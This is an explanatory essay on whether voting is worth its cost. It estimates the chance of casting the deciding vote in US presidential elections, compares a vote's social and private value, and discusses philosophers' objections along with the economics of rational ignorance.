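No US presidential election has ever come down to one vote, so any estimate has to come from forecasts. Because of the Electoral College, it has two parts:

chance of deciding the election = (chance that your state's electoral votes are needed to win) × (chance that your state is tied if they are needed)

The last condition matters because states tend to move together. Utah's electoral votes might be needed in a close national race, but in such a race Utah would almost certainly vote Republican by a wide margin. Its chance of a tie has to be calculated for a close national race, not for a year in which Democrats win everywhere.

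Suppose your state has a million other voters and a 5 percent chance of being needed to decide the presidency. If it is needed, you forecast an even race there, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The chance of a tie is then 1 in 75,000, as in the previous section's table, and your chance of deciding the presidency is 5 percent of that, or 1 in 1.5 million.

Forecasters simulate thousands of elections, with polling errors that can affect one state, a region or the whole country. They count how often the national result depends on each state and look at how that state's vote is distributed in those cases. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) used a similar forecasting model for the 1992 election. The table compares its estimate with later ones.

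| Election | Estimated chance that one vote decides it | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | About 1 in 10 million, varying about tenfold between states | Gelman and colleagues |
| 2008 | 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado; 1 in 60 million on average | Gelman and colleagues |
| 2016 | 1 in 1 million in New Hampshire and Colorado; 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania | Gelman |
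| 2024 | About 1 in 1.8 million in Pennsylvania; about 1 in 15 million on average | Calculated from Nate Silver's forecast |

The chances were lower in 2008 because Barack Obama led comfortably in the polls, so a single state's electoral votes were unlikely to decide the election. The 2024 race looked much closer. In the forecast by the polling site 538, a single state was decisive in slightly more than one in eight simulations. Pennsylvania was that state in about 17 percent of those cases, according to Good Morning America's *The 2024 election could come down to a single tipping-point state*. That is about 2 percent of all simulations, more than for any other state.

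The 2024 figures in the table come from an experiment Silver ran that summer, when Kamala Harris was choosing a running mate. Adding one percentage point to her margin in Pennsylvania, or about 68,000 votes, raised her chance of winning the presidency from 47.7 to 49.6 percent. Each extra vote from someone who would otherwise have stayed home therefore raised her chance by about 1 in 3.6 million. Switching a vote from Donald Trump to Harris had twice the effect, or 1 in 1.8 million, which is the figure to compare with the earlier years. Silver rated a Pennsylvania vote at 8.2 times the national average, so the average for a switched vote was about 1 in 15 million.

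These estimates depend on how uncertain the forecast is. Silver's model gave the margin in Pennsylvania a standard deviation of about 5 points, and halving that would roughly double the estimated chance of a tie there. Estimates for safe states are much less reliable, because they depend on how often forecasts miss by a huge amount. Some were around 1 in a billion or lower in 2016. Gelman calls numbers that small speculative, but considers the 1-in-a-million figures for swing states fairly reliable, since you can get similar ones just by counting the realistic results in a state.

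## When is the chance of deciding an election worth the cost of voting?

If you are right about which of two candidates is better, the question is whether a small chance of getting that candidate elected is worth the trip to the polls.

Write N for the number of people the result affects, and b for the average benefit to each of them if the better candidate wins. The total at stake is b × N. If a coin toss breaks ties, voting instead of staying home raises the better candidate's chance of winning by T/2, so

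private value = T × b / 2

social value = T × b × N / 2

The first formula assumes that you gain as much as the average person.

### A worked example

Suppose a million other people vote, the result affects a million people, and the better candidate would leave each of them $100 better off on average. You forecast an even race with a standard deviation of 3 points, so T is 1 in 75,000, as in the earlier forecast table. The social value of your vote is $100 million divided by 150,000, or about $667. The private value is $100 divided by 150,000, or less than a tenth of a cent.

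If voting costs you $20 in time and fares, the expected benefit to society is more than 30 times that. For your own expected benefit alone to justify the $20, the outcome would have to be worth $3 million to you.

The next table repeats the calculation for less even races. The results are the same whether the better candidate is ahead or behind, because a tie is equally far from the forecast in both cases.

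| Expected share for the leading candidate | T | Social value | Private value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 in 75,000 | $667 | 0.07 cents |
| 53% | 1 in 124,000 | $403 | 0.04 cents |
| 56% | 1 in 556,000 | $90 | 0.009 cents |
| 60% | 1 in 19 million | $2.60 | 0.0003 cents |

If the favorite's expected vote share is 53 percent, voting is still easily worth $20. Its social value falls to $20 at an expected share of about 58 percent, when the underdog has a 0.4 percent chance of winning. At 60 percent, the value is only $2.60, or about $8 if the forecast has fatter tails.

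That cutoff changes surprisingly little with the amounts of money involved. Raising the cost of voting to $100 lowers it from 58 to 56 percent, and raising the stakes tenfold, to $1,000 per person, only increases it to 60 percent. Trust in the polls matters about as much. With the original stakes and cost, a standard deviation of 2 points puts the cutoff below 56 percent, and one of 4 points puts it at 60 percent.

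### Why the size of the electorate nearly cancels out

When the split is uncertain, T is about f(½)/n, the forecast density at an even split divided by the number of other voters. The two formulas then become

private value ≈ f(½) × b / (2n)

social value ≈ f(½) × b × (N/n) / 2

A vote's private value falls as the number of voters grows. Its social value depends on the number of voters only through N/n, the number of people affected per voter, which need not change as a country grows. With the same forecast and the same $100 per person, a vote is worth about $667 to society in either a town of 10,000 voters or a country of 100 million. Its private value is about 7 cents in the town and less than a thousandth of a cent in the country.

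The cancellation is only approximate. N is larger than n because it includes children and other nonvoters. In US presidential elections it is about twice as large, and larger still if you count foreigners. Also, if percentage margins narrow with electorate size as slowly as Gelman and colleagues found, a vote in an electorate 100 times larger is about 60 percent more valuable to society.

In *Correspondence*, a letter to a philosophy journal, Parfit (1981) used the same reasoning against two essays that had told act utilitarians to ignore tiny chances. An act utilitarian chooses whatever act has the highest expected benefit for everyone. Parfit took the chance of deciding a US presidential election to be 1 in 100 million and multiplied it by 200 million Americans, which gives two. Voting is therefore worthwhile if the average American would gain more than half the cost of the vote from the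 better candidate winning. Parfit thought a person would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt that. If a coin toss breaks ties, the average gain has to exceed the whole cost, which is still a modest requirement.

Few people care about strangers as much as about themselves. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan allow for this in their 2007 article by multiplying other people's benefits by a weight, α, between 0 (a selfish voter) and 1 (a utilitarian). A vote is then worth roughly T/2 × (b + α × b × N) to the voter. In the even race above, an α of 0.1 makes the vote worth $67, and an α of 0.03 covers the $20. Even a mildly generous voter's reasons for voting barely weaken as the electorate grows, because the α × b × N term dominates in any large electorate.

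The philosopher Michael Huemer, in a passage that Barnett quotes, doubts that anyone is generous enough for the vote to be worth casting. He guesses that people value their own lives at least thousands of times more than a stranger's, and perhaps millions or billions of times more. If a voter gives a stranger's interests a thousandth of the weight of their own (α = 0.001), the vote is worth 67 cents to them. Barnett replies that people can be altruistic for a while, as when they support a policy because they think it is good for society. Gelman (2007), in *Yes, it is rational to vote*, similarly cites surveys in which voters choose the candidate they think will be better for the country.

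That is good evidence about how people choose a candidate, but weaker evidence that they would give up $20 for strangers, since judging a policy impartially requires no sacrifice. Donations are a better test. Someone who gives $100 to a charity because it will bring strangers $1,000 of benefit is acting as if α were at least 0.1, and many people give on such terms. Huemer's point also concerns only what voters want, so the moral case for voting still holds if people ought to care more about strangers than they do.

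### Barnett's theorem

Barnett turns the argument into a short theorem for a voter who counts everyone's interests equally. Let c be the cost of voting. The theorem needs two conditions:

- Stakes condition: the average benefit is more than twice the cost of voting, or b > 2c.
- Chances condition: the chance of a tie is at least one divided by the number of citizens, or T ≥ 1/N.

The social value is ½ × b × N × T. N × T is at least 1 by the chances condition, so the social value is at least ½ × b. ½ × b is greater than c by the stakes condition, so the vote is worth more than it costs.

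The chances condition follows from Barnett's bound on T whenever the underdog has at least a 10 percent chance of winning. If voting costs $20, the stakes condition requires an average benefit of more than $40. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a vote to be worth its cost. In the 60 percent race above, T is far below one in a million, but if the stakes were $1,000 per person, the vote would be worth $26, which is more than the $20 cost.

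The theorem also explains the $135 that Barnett calculated for Brennan's example. A candidate worth $33 billion to 122 million voters is worth about $270 to each, and $135 is half of that. In a competitive race, a vote does at least as much good, on average, as giving one person half of what the better candidate is worth to the typical citizen. This makes the result easier to understand, because giving a stranger $135 can clearly be worth an hour of someone's time.

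### How often are the stakes high enough?

Barnett argues that ordinary elections often meet the stakes condition easily. The US government collects about $10,000 per citizen in taxes each year. If one candidate would spend it 5 percent more efficiently, the difference is $500 per citizen. Barnett also cites estimates that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost between $1.4 trillion and $3.5 trillion, or more than $4,000 per citizen.

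The war figure overstates what an election decides, because neither candidate is certain to start a war or to avoid one. But if one candidate were ten percentage points less likely to start a war on that scale, the expected saving would still exceed $400 per citizen. The budget example also works with an improvement much smaller than 5 percent. Improving one year's spending by 0.4 percent is worth $40 per citizen.

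The candidates may differ less than they appear to. In *It’s EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn’t EA* (2020), published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan objects that people who defend voting this way often just make up a value for the difference between two parties, and that much research finds parties have little or no effect on policy. ("EA" is effective altruism, the project of doing as much good as possible with the time and money one gives.) Brennan also compares voting to buying a lottery ticket without knowing the prize or the odds. *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis* (2020), a blog post, answers that a precise and persuasive estimate would take a lot of work, but so would showing that most people have no good reason to prefer either candidate.

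An uncertain benefit, b, still counts at its expected value, which is $505 if b is equally likely to be $10 or $1,000. Brennan's complaint is stronger against confident claims that a vote is worth $50,000 than against the modest claim that b is above $40.

The stakes condition is most likely to fail when an election mainly moves benefits from one group to another. Barnett mentions a contest between a candidate who would help rural voters and one who would help urban voters. Suppose the rural candidate would make half a million rural people $1,000 richer and half a million urban people $1,000 poorer. Everyone has $1,000 at stake, but b and the social value of a vote are both zero. If the urban people would lose only $800 each, b is $100 and the vote is worth $667 again.

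People who care only about their own group can still find such an election well worth voting in. With T at 1 in 75,000, a rural voter who ignores urban losses would value a vote at $3,333, and an urban voter who ignores rural gains would value a vote for the other side at the same amount. Both could have strong reasons to vote even though the election has no net value across the two groups.

A dollar may also do more good for some people than for others. Barnett's clearest example is a referendum on cutting taxes for every household below the median income. The average benefit would be high, Barnett says, if the downsides were small, but the lost revenue has to be made up, so much of the benefit would probably be a transfer from other people. Suppose the richer half pays $1,000 each, the poorer half receives it, and a dollar does twice as much good for the poorer half. Measured in dollars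 to the richer half, the poorer half gains $2,000 each, so the average net benefit is $500. Elections about redistribution can easily meet the stakes condition, but only if one accepts a view about fairness or need that the losing side may reject.

### Is a vote worth thousands of dollars?

Some published estimates are much higher than $667. *Vote for Charity's Sake* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2008) compares a presidential vote in a battleground state to giving $30,000 to $50,000 to other people. At a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, this implies that electing the better candidate is worth $300 billion to $500 billion, or at least $1,000 per American. Gelman's 2007 essay assumes only $50 per American, or $15 billion for 300 million people (the essay misprints this as $1.5 billion). At the same odds, a vote is then worth $1,500.

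*Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity*, a post on the forum LessWrong during the 2012 presidential race, gives three estimates that vary widely and differ in every input. The fourth column allows for doubt about which candidate is better by subtracting the chance of being wrong from the chance of being right.

| Estimate | Chance of deciding | Value of the better candidate | Adjustment for doubt | Value of the vote |
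| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 1 in 100 million | $100 billion | 55% − 45% = 0.1 | $100 |
| The writer's own | 1 in 5 million | $700 billion | 70% − 30% = 0.4 | $56,000 |
| High | 1 in 3.5 million | $7 trillion | 90% − 10% = 0.8 | $1.6 million |

The post gives the last figure as $1.2 million because it subtracts 30 percent from 90 percent when it should subtract 10 percent. With that corrected, the high estimate is 16,000 times the cautious one. The two estimates differ by a factor of 70 in the value of the better candidate, about 29 in the chance of deciding the election, and 8 in the adjustment for doubt.

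The largest factor has the least evidence behind it. The $7 trillion is the difference between Barack Obama's and Mitt Romney's proposed budgets, and the $700 billion is a guess that a tenth of that difference matters. Moving a dollar to a better use gains only the difference in benefit between the two uses. If the dollar would do 90 cents of good under one candidate and a dollar of good under the other, the gain is 10 cents. The writer admits that the $700 billion feels arbitrary, and settles on about $1,000 as a reasonable value for a vote.

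In a safe state, the chance of deciding the election matters far more. The writer voted in California and used a chance of 1 in 5 million. A commenter points out that a later paper by Gelman and colleagues put the chance for Californians at 1 in a billion in 2008. Changing only that number cuts the $56,000 to $280.

In *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours similarly calculates that a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election gives a US voter influence over $1.75 million, because the government spends about $17.5 trillion over four years. 80,000 Hours recognizes that this figure measures spending rather than benefit, and elsewhere estimates that a well-cast vote is worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. For a vote to be worth $100,000 at those odds, electing the better candidate would have to be worth $1 trillion,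 or nearly 6 percent of the four-year budget.

Its two more specific examples are easier to judge. If one party would spend 0.5 percent of national income on foreign aid and the other 0.3 percent, a vote for the first party moves an expected $17,800 into aid. If one candidate has a 1 in 500 chance of starting a nuclear war and the other 1 in 1,000, and each American would pay $1 million to avoid dying in it, a vote for the safer candidate is worth about $25,000. The second figure depends on a difference of one in a thousand that nobody can measure, but the example shows that rare disasters can matter more than the budget.

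Commenters on the LessWrong post argue for a different limit on what a vote is worth. If a donation of a few hundred dollars to a campaign produces one more vote, they say, your own vote can't be worth $56,000 to you. 80,000 Hours collected estimates of $30 to $1,000 per extra vote. But the commenters confuse what a vote achieves with what it costs to replace. A fire extinguisher might save a $300,000 house, but losing the extinguisher costs you only the price of a new one. The limit applies to someone who would otherwise donate to win extra votes, and even that person may do best by voting. In one commenter's example, an hour at the polls produces one vote, while donating an hour's pay of $50 produces an eighth of a vote at $400 each.

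Brennan also objects to these dollar values because votes cancel. If voting for a Democrat is like donating $5,000, he asks, isn't voting for a Republican like stealing $5,000? In expected value it is, if the Democrat really is better, but that doesn't make the vote for the Democrat worth any less. If your neighbor's vote for the worse candidate does $667 of expected harm, your vote for the better one undoes harm that would remain if you stayed home.

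### Are the chances too small to count?

Some people accept this arithmetic and still find it absurd to act on a 1 in 100 million chance. Barnett admits feeling this way when voting in large elections, and notes that philosophers have independent worries about how decision theory treats tiny probabilities.

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) replies with the example of a nuclear reactor. Each of its many components has a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing and causing a catastrophe. If engineers ignored every chance that small, there would soon be a catastrophe, given enough components and reactors.

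The reply works well against a rule of ignoring small chances one at a time, but the reactor differs from voting. The engineer's small risks add up to a large one, so a defender of the rule could say that the engineer should consider them together. One person's chances of deciding an election remain small even when added together, since fifteen presidential votes at 1 in 10 million each give a total chance of about 1 in 670,000.

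Parfit's 1981 letter has a version that avoids this problem. Parfit writes that it may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But a nuclear engineer who faces a single one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people should surely think about it. Neither risk is repeated, and the cases differ only in the number of people who could die. This is closer to an election, where a large electorate makes the chance of deciding the result small and the number of people who benefit large.

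People also act on tiny chances in daily life. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ethics and the Expected Consequences of Voting* (2020) gives the example of fastening a child's seatbelt, which will almost certainly make no difference on any particular trip. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so the risk of a death on a ten-mile drive is around 1 in 8 million, about the same as a swing-state voter's chance of deciding the presidency. But fastening a seatbelt takes two seconds, while voting may take an hour. The example shows that chances this small can matter, but not whether they matter enough to justify the time spent voting.

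The worry about tiny probabilities is more serious when they are far smaller than the chance of deciding an election. If you always multiply chances by values, a large enough prize can justify giving up almost anything for a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of winning it. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains that fanaticism is hard to avoid because it follows from principles that seem obvious, such as preferring a higher chance of more good to a lower chance of less. But you can reject fanaticism and still vote. A rule that ignores chances below one in a trillion would still count the chance that a swing-state vote decides the election, and a rule strict enough to ignore that chance would also ignore the chance that a seatbelt saves your life on a single trip.

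### Could the same hour do more good elsewhere?

The $20 cost of voting used so far covers the voter's own time and money. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible would instead compare voting with the good they could do in the hour it takes to vote.

In *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, the philosopher Freiman imagines that you see a baseball hit a child in the eye on your way to the polls. You can save her sight by driving her to the hospital, but you will miss the vote. Clearly you should drive her. Freiman argues that every election presents the same choice, because instead of voting you could work a few hours of overtime and give $50 to a charity that prevents blindness, which Freiman says is enough to save one person's sight.

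The story calls the vote "inconsequential," which is the point in dispute, but its comparison can hold without that assumption. 80,000 Hours considers a charity that does as much good with $1 as you would do by giving $100 to people in your own country. If you earn $20 an hour, donating an hour's pay to such a charity would do $2,000 of good. That is three times the $667 in the even race above, so working and donating would do more good than voting. Voting would do more good only if the stakes were above $300 per person. In a battleground state, where Edlin and colleagues value a vote at $30,000 or more, you would need to earn and donate at least $300 in the hour to match it.

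The objection that people could do more good by working and donating their pay is therefore strong in ordinary elections and weak in the most important ones, provided that they would actually do so. A reader of Freiman's post asks whether he worked overtime and donated the money last election day, or just didn't vote. Most salaried people can't turn a spare hour into pay, and the hour they spend voting usually comes out of leisure. Freiman responds to the suggestion that people could both vote and donate by saying they should skip voting and donate more, just as someone who buys index funds and lottery tickets should put all the money into the funds. This is right for a person with a fixed amount of time for helping others, but not for one who votes partly from habit or enjoyment and would never have used that hour to earn money for charity.

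In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, Freiman (2025) states the principle more carefully. He argues that the time people give to others should go where it helps most, but takes no position on how much time they should give. In his example, hundreds of children are drowning in a lake, and you can either help build a fence around it or work as a lifeguard. If the fence already has too many builders, or too few to succeed even with your help, and a lifeguard will save several children, you should obviously be a lifeguard.

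The example leaves out the chance that the fence needs exactly one more builder, which is the chance that matters in an election. Including it doesn't change the conclusion if the fence would save 300 children. With a 1 in 75,000 chance that your help would complete the fence, you would save far less than one child on average. But if the fence would save a million children, you would save about 13 on average, and should probably help build it. The number of people a national election affects is closer to a million than to 300, though rarely are all their lives at stake.

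Freiman's other example is a heart surgeon who can either vote or use the time to save a patient. On any plausible estimate of a vote's value, the surgeon should operate. According to 80,000 Hours, the US government will spend about $7 million to save a life. That is many times the value of even a battleground vote. But few voters face that choice, and the surgeon could vote on a day off or by mail.

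The chance of deciding an election is weakest as a reason to vote in a safe state. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* points out that Barnett doesn't discuss voters in safe states, and gives the example of New Jersey in 2020, where the winner had well over a 99 percent chance of winning. Brennan and Freiman (2025), in *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote*, use the more extreme case of Washington, DC, where a forecast gave a voter a 1 in 240 trillion chance of deciding the 2020 election. They compare spending an hour registering and voting there with donating an hour's pay, $100, to an effective charity.

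Even if electing the better candidate were worth $1,000 to every American, a vote at those odds would have an expected benefit of less than a tenth of a cent for all Americans combined. Estimates of such small odds are unreliable, but this one would have to be too low by a factor of about 30,000 for the vote to be worth $20. A Washington voter may still have good reason to turn out for a close local race on the same ballot, which Gelman's essay also gives as a reason to vote in safe states. Other reasons to vote don't depend on the result, such as fulfilling a civic duty, expressing a preference or avoiding complicity in what the government does.

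Brennan and Freiman grant that the opportunity cost of voting isn't always high, but their argument succeeds against its target, the claim that everyone has a duty to vote. They also show that the better use of an hour may itself be political. Someone who drives a hundred people to the polls and doesn't vote does more for turnout than someone who only votes. 80,000 Hours reports experiments suggesting that a personal appeal can make a friend up to 10 percentage points more likely to vote. If the friend shares your view, that appeal takes a minute and is worth up to $67 in the even race.

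All of these comparisons assume that voting takes about an hour. Econlib's *How Is Voting Like the SAT* repeats Freiman's comparison of voting to the American college entrance exam, which takes a few hours to sit but years of learning to do well on. For someone who would need 40 hours of study to vote sensibly, at $20 an hour, the studying alone would cost $800, which is more than the vote's total value to everyone in the even race. Someone who follows politics for pleasure has already done the studying and only needs to make the trip.

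## Is it worth becoming informed before you vote?

The $667 value of a vote in an even race assumes that you know which candidate is better. Suppose instead that you pick the better one with probability q, your accuracy. If the other votes tie, voting for the better candidate instead of staying home gains half of the total at stake, b × N, because a coin toss would otherwise decide. Voting for the worse candidate loses the same amount. The gain has probability q and the loss has probability 1 − q, so

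social value = (2q − 1) × T × b × N / 2

At q = 1 this is the earlier formula. At q = 1/2 the value is zero, because you are as likely to do harm as good, and below 1/2 it is negative.

In the same election as before, with a million other voters, a million people affected, $100 at stake for each of them and T at 1 in 75,000, a vote is worth $133 to society if your accuracy is 60 percent, and minus $133 if it is 40 percent. Its value covers the $20 cost of a trip to the polls once your accuracy reaches 51.5 percent, slightly better than a coin flip.

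### What is a better judgment worth?

Now suppose you are going to vote anyway, and some reading would raise your accuracy by x. From the formula,

gain to society = T × b × N × x

gain to you = T × b × x

This calculation omits the factor of one half because studying helps when it switches your vote from the worse candidate to the better one, and that matters twice as much as voting instead of staying home. Raising your chance of picking the better candidate from 60 to 70 percent is worth $133 to society and about a hundredth of a cent to you.

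The table repeats this for less even races. It also gives the accuracy at which a vote is worth $20 to society.

| Expected share for the leading candidate | Accuracy needed for a $20 vote | Gain to society from raising accuracy by 10 points | Gain to you |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51.5% | $133 | 0.013 cents |
| 53% | 52.5% | $81 | 0.008 cents |
| 56% | 61% | $18 | 0.002 cents |
| 60% | none is enough | 53 cents | 0.00005 cents |

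A closer race raises both gains, but the ratio between them is always N, here a million. Study is therefore more valuable in a close election, but the voter who studies still gets the same share of that value. Even someone with an unusually large personal stake of $10,000 would gain only 1.3 cents from the same ten points of accuracy.

### How many hours of study?

To estimate how many hours these gains take, we need to know how fast study improves accuracy. Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, writes accuracy as 1/2 + x and assumes that each further improvement costs more than the last. On a simple curve of this kind, a voter who starts at 50 percent needs one hour to reach 60 percent, four hours to reach 70 and nine to reach 80. These numbers are invented, and the curve is too generous at high accuracy because it implies that a voter becomes certain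 after 25 hours, which nobody does. At $20 an hour, the study costs $2,000 × x².

It makes sense to keep studying until the next percentage point of accuracy costs more than it is worth. In the even race, each point is worth $13.33 to society. On this curve, the next point costs about $4 at 60 percent accuracy, $8 at 70 percent and $12 at 80 percent, and it reaches $13.33 at about 83 percent. The best amount of study for society is therefore about 11 hours, which costs $222. Your vote would then be worth $444, or about $200 after subtracting the cost of the study and the trip.

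If you count only the benefit to yourself, the best amount of time to study is 40 billionths of a second. Your gain per point is a million times smaller, so it is worth making only a millionth of the improvement, which on this curve takes a trillionth of the time.

On any plausible curve, practically no study is worth doing for your own benefit, but the amount worth doing for society's benefit depends heavily on which curve we choose. If study were ten times slower, so that reaching 60 percent took ten hours, the best amount would be just over an hour, which would bring you to 53 percent. The vote would then be worth only $2 more than the combined cost of the study and the trip. Much of the argument about ignorant voters is about how steep this curve is.

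Voting is also no longer worthwhile in some elections once the cost of study is included. A perfectly informed vote was worth its $20 cost as long as the favorite's expected share was no more than 58 percent. For someone who starts with no knowledge, the cutoff is just under 55 percent, even on the original, faster curve.

### Rational ignorance

Downs described the gap between the two calculations in 1957. You benefit from a well-informed electorate whether or not you have studied the issues yourself, and you can't fix a badly informed one alone. Either way, Downs wrote, "the individual is motivated to shirk his share of the costs" (quoted in Martinelli). For a great many citizens, he thought, rational behavior "excludes any investment whatever in political information per se" (quoted in Whatcom Community College's textbook chapter *Public Economy*). Staying uninformed for this reason is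 called rational ignorance.

Economists would call the $133 an uncompensated benefit to others. A million people share it and none of them pays you for it, so you have almost no self-interested reason to produce it. A voter who ignores this benefit makes the same mistake, if it is one, as a factory that ignores the harm its smoke does to its neighbors.

People avoid considerable work by staying uninformed. According to Gibbons's *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, a voter would need to know the candidates' platforms, the likely effects of their policies, which officials are responsible for which results, and which problems a government can be expected to solve, and then analyze and evaluate all of this. Downs acknowledged that some people collect political information because they enjoy it, and for them the enjoyment may outweigh the effort.

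The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman thinks most voters never calculate whether becoming informed is worth the effort. He argues in Cato Unbound's *Three Concluding Points on Rational Ignorance* (2013) that anyone who votes for a particular candidate, rather than picking at random, must think they know enough to prefer that candidate. It is then "logically impossible" for them to have deliberately kept themselves underinformed by their own standards. He thinks voters are ignorant because politics looks simple to them and they don't realize how much there is to know. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, whose book Friedman was criticizing, replies in Cato Unbound's *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013) that most political ignorance is rational.

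Friedman's logical point fails because knowing enough is a matter of degree. A voter with a 60 percent chance of picking the better candidate has a good reason to prefer one, but also knows that the preference could easily be wrong. It can be sensible for that voter to vote without spending ten more hours reading first.

His doubts about what goes on in voters' heads are harder to dismiss. Gibbons supports them by reporting that most people who don't register to vote give reasons other than the small chance of making a difference. But Gibbons also points out that people can respond to incentives unknowingly, so somebody who has never thought about ties may still have gradually stopped following political news because it never benefits them. That seems plausible to me, since few people could say when they decided not to learn about their county's water board.

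The dispute matters to anyone who wants voters to know more. If ignorance is a response to incentives, rewards for learning might reduce it. Gibbons argues that the complexity of the information matters more than the reason people lack it. A small prize could probably get people to learn their representative's name, but no ordinary prize would be enough for them to learn how to judge a tax reform.

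### What narrows the gap

Caring about other people does the most to narrow the gap between the benefit of becoming informed and its cost. If a voter gives everyone else's interests a weight of α, ten points of accuracy are worth about α × $133 to them, so an α of 0.1 raises the value from a hundredth of a cent to $13. On the cost curve above, that still justifies only about seven minutes of reading, a hundredth of the time that an α of 1 would justify.

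The same voter may still have good reason to vote. Someone who is already 80 percent accurate from following the news would value the vote at $40, twice the cost of the trip. Raising that accuracy by another ten percentage points would be worth $13 to them and cost $140. Somin (2006) concludes more generally in *Knowledge about Ignorance* that it is often rational to vote and irrational to become well informed.

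Somin's example uses a presidential election in which a voter has a 1 in 100 million chance of casting the deciding vote. Electing the better candidate is worth $5,000 to each of 300 million people, and the voter cares about each of the others a thousandth as much as about themselves. The vote is worth $15 to the voter and costs $10 to cast. It is worth $15 only if the voter is certain to pick the better candidate, and less than $10 if the chance of doing so is under 83 percent. Raising that chance by ten percentage points would add $3 to the vote's value, which a worker paid $20 an hour earns in nine minutes.

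In a blog debate about this example, Lindgren objects in *Rational Voting* that it makes the voter absurdly generous. Such a voter would value a guaranteed victory at $1.5 billion for other people's sake and only $5,000 for their own. Lindgren finds a total of $5,000 to $50,000 more believable, which would make the vote worth a twentieth of a cent at most. Somin answers that people can be moderately generous without being willing to make large sacrifices. Many people who give $100 to charity would never give $50,000, even if the larger gift did 500 times as much good.

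That is a fair answer about large sacrifices, and voters only have to make a small one. But it doesn't show that people's concern grows in proportion to the number of strangers they could help. If helping 300 million people feels only slightly more important than helping a thousand, most of the $15 disappears, and so does most of the reason to study.

Conflicting interests lower the value of study to society, which narrows the gap between that value and what the voter gains. In the earlier example, a rural candidate would make half a million people $1,000 richer and half a million others $1,000 poorer. A rural voter who becomes ten points better at telling which candidate favors the countryside gains $667 for rural people and loses $667 for urban people. The voter's own gain is about an eighth of a cent, while society's is zero. If both sides study hard, they spend thousands of hours working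 against each other. Where the candidates differ in competence or honesty, nearly everyone gains from better judgment, and the gap is as wide as before.

Becoming informed takes less effort when voters can use what others already know. An Econlib reader, commenting on Freiman's comparison of voting with the SAT, points out that voters, unlike students, may bring a cheat sheet, so a group can share the research. If one person's research raises the accuracy of 20 friends by ten points each, it is worth about $2,700 to society. In *Is It Rational to Be an Ignorant Voter?*, Boyd (2020) similarly proposes reducing the effort with websites that collect what voters need to know. He thinks this is more promising than appeals to duty, partly because it is hard to tell when anyone has fulfilled a duty to be informed.

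Shortcuts like these also take effort, because voters have to work out which friend, party or website to trust. Gibbons considers that effort great enough to bring back much of the original problem. But asking a sensible friend is still far quicker than taking a course in economics, and the friend's advice only has to be slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

Abstaining is another way to use what others know. *Aggregating Information by Voting* compares it to taking an expert's advice, since a citizen who doesn't vote leaves the choice to better-informed people. The next section covers when abstaining is wise.

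### Can voters tell who is better?

So far we have assumed that the voter starts with at least a 50 percent chance of picking the better candidate. Critics of the case for voting doubt that most people do, or that they can improve their chances much with reasonable effort.

If one candidate is better for the public, the voters' average accuracy is that candidate's share of the vote, which is 50 percent in an exact tie. So in the elections where a vote is most likely to matter, the average vote does no good, and a voter who expects to do some good needs a reason to think they are more accurate than average. Accuracy could still vary widely, with half the voters at 80 percent and the other half at 20. The average also counts votes for the worse candidate as mistakes even when people knowingly put their own interests first.

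In *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism* (2023), Brennan and Freiman argue that the issues dividing candidates are too complex for most people to form justified beliefs about who would do better. Gibbons takes this to mean that only a small, unusually well-informed group has a good case for voting. Brennan wrote on Bleeding Heart Libertarians in 2020 that someone who cares only about consequences will almost never vote, and will probably realize that they can't judge which party is better. He argued that the rare person who can judge, and who has a large audience, should try to persuade as many people as possible to vote the right way.

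Freiman's comparison with the SAT is about effort, and Lane (2025), in *Expert Disagreement and the Duty to Vote*, makes a related criticism of Barnett and of Julia Maskivker, who defends a duty to vote well. Both rely on the claim that voting takes little effort and does a lot of good. But only casting the ballot is easy, and a ballot reliably does good only if the voter has also put in the work of becoming informed.

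For a voter with perfect accuracy and a $20 trip, Barnett's theorem required the better candidate to be worth more than $40 per person. If the voter first spends $222 to become 83 percent accurate, that threshold rises to about $730. Only $100 per person is at stake in our even race, but becoming informed and voting is still worthwhile because the chance of a tie is 13 times the one in N that the theorem assumes as a minimum. It would not be worthwhile for the same stakes if the chance were only one in N.

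In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that the public's errors about economics lean one way, for example towards underrating the benefits of foreign trade. Random ignorance pulls a voter's accuracy towards 50 percent, where the vote is worthless, but a shared bias can pull it below 50 percent, where the vote does harm. His explanation for the bias, which he calls rational irrationality, extends Downs's. Giving up a comfortable false belief takes effort, and a voter loses almost nothing by keeping it. In the even race, a bias that cuts someone's accuracy from 60 to 40 percent costs society $267 and the voter less than three hundredths of a cent.

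This objection is the most worrying because the voters it applies to don't know it does, so they can't act on it. If they knew they picked the better candidate only 40 percent of the time, they could vote for the other one and be right 60 percent of the time. It is less clear how often bias about policy leads people to choose the worse candidate. If both candidates share the public's mistakes about trade, those mistakes don't affect who wins, and voters may still be able to tell which of the two is honest.

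Brennan also objects on moral grounds, and this objection doesn't depend on the average result. In an essay published by Berfrois, he argues that people should vote only for what they believe, with good reason, will promote the common good, and otherwise not vote. As Lane explains the argument, someone who votes for good policies without good reasons still imposes a risk on everyone else.

### When the experts disagree

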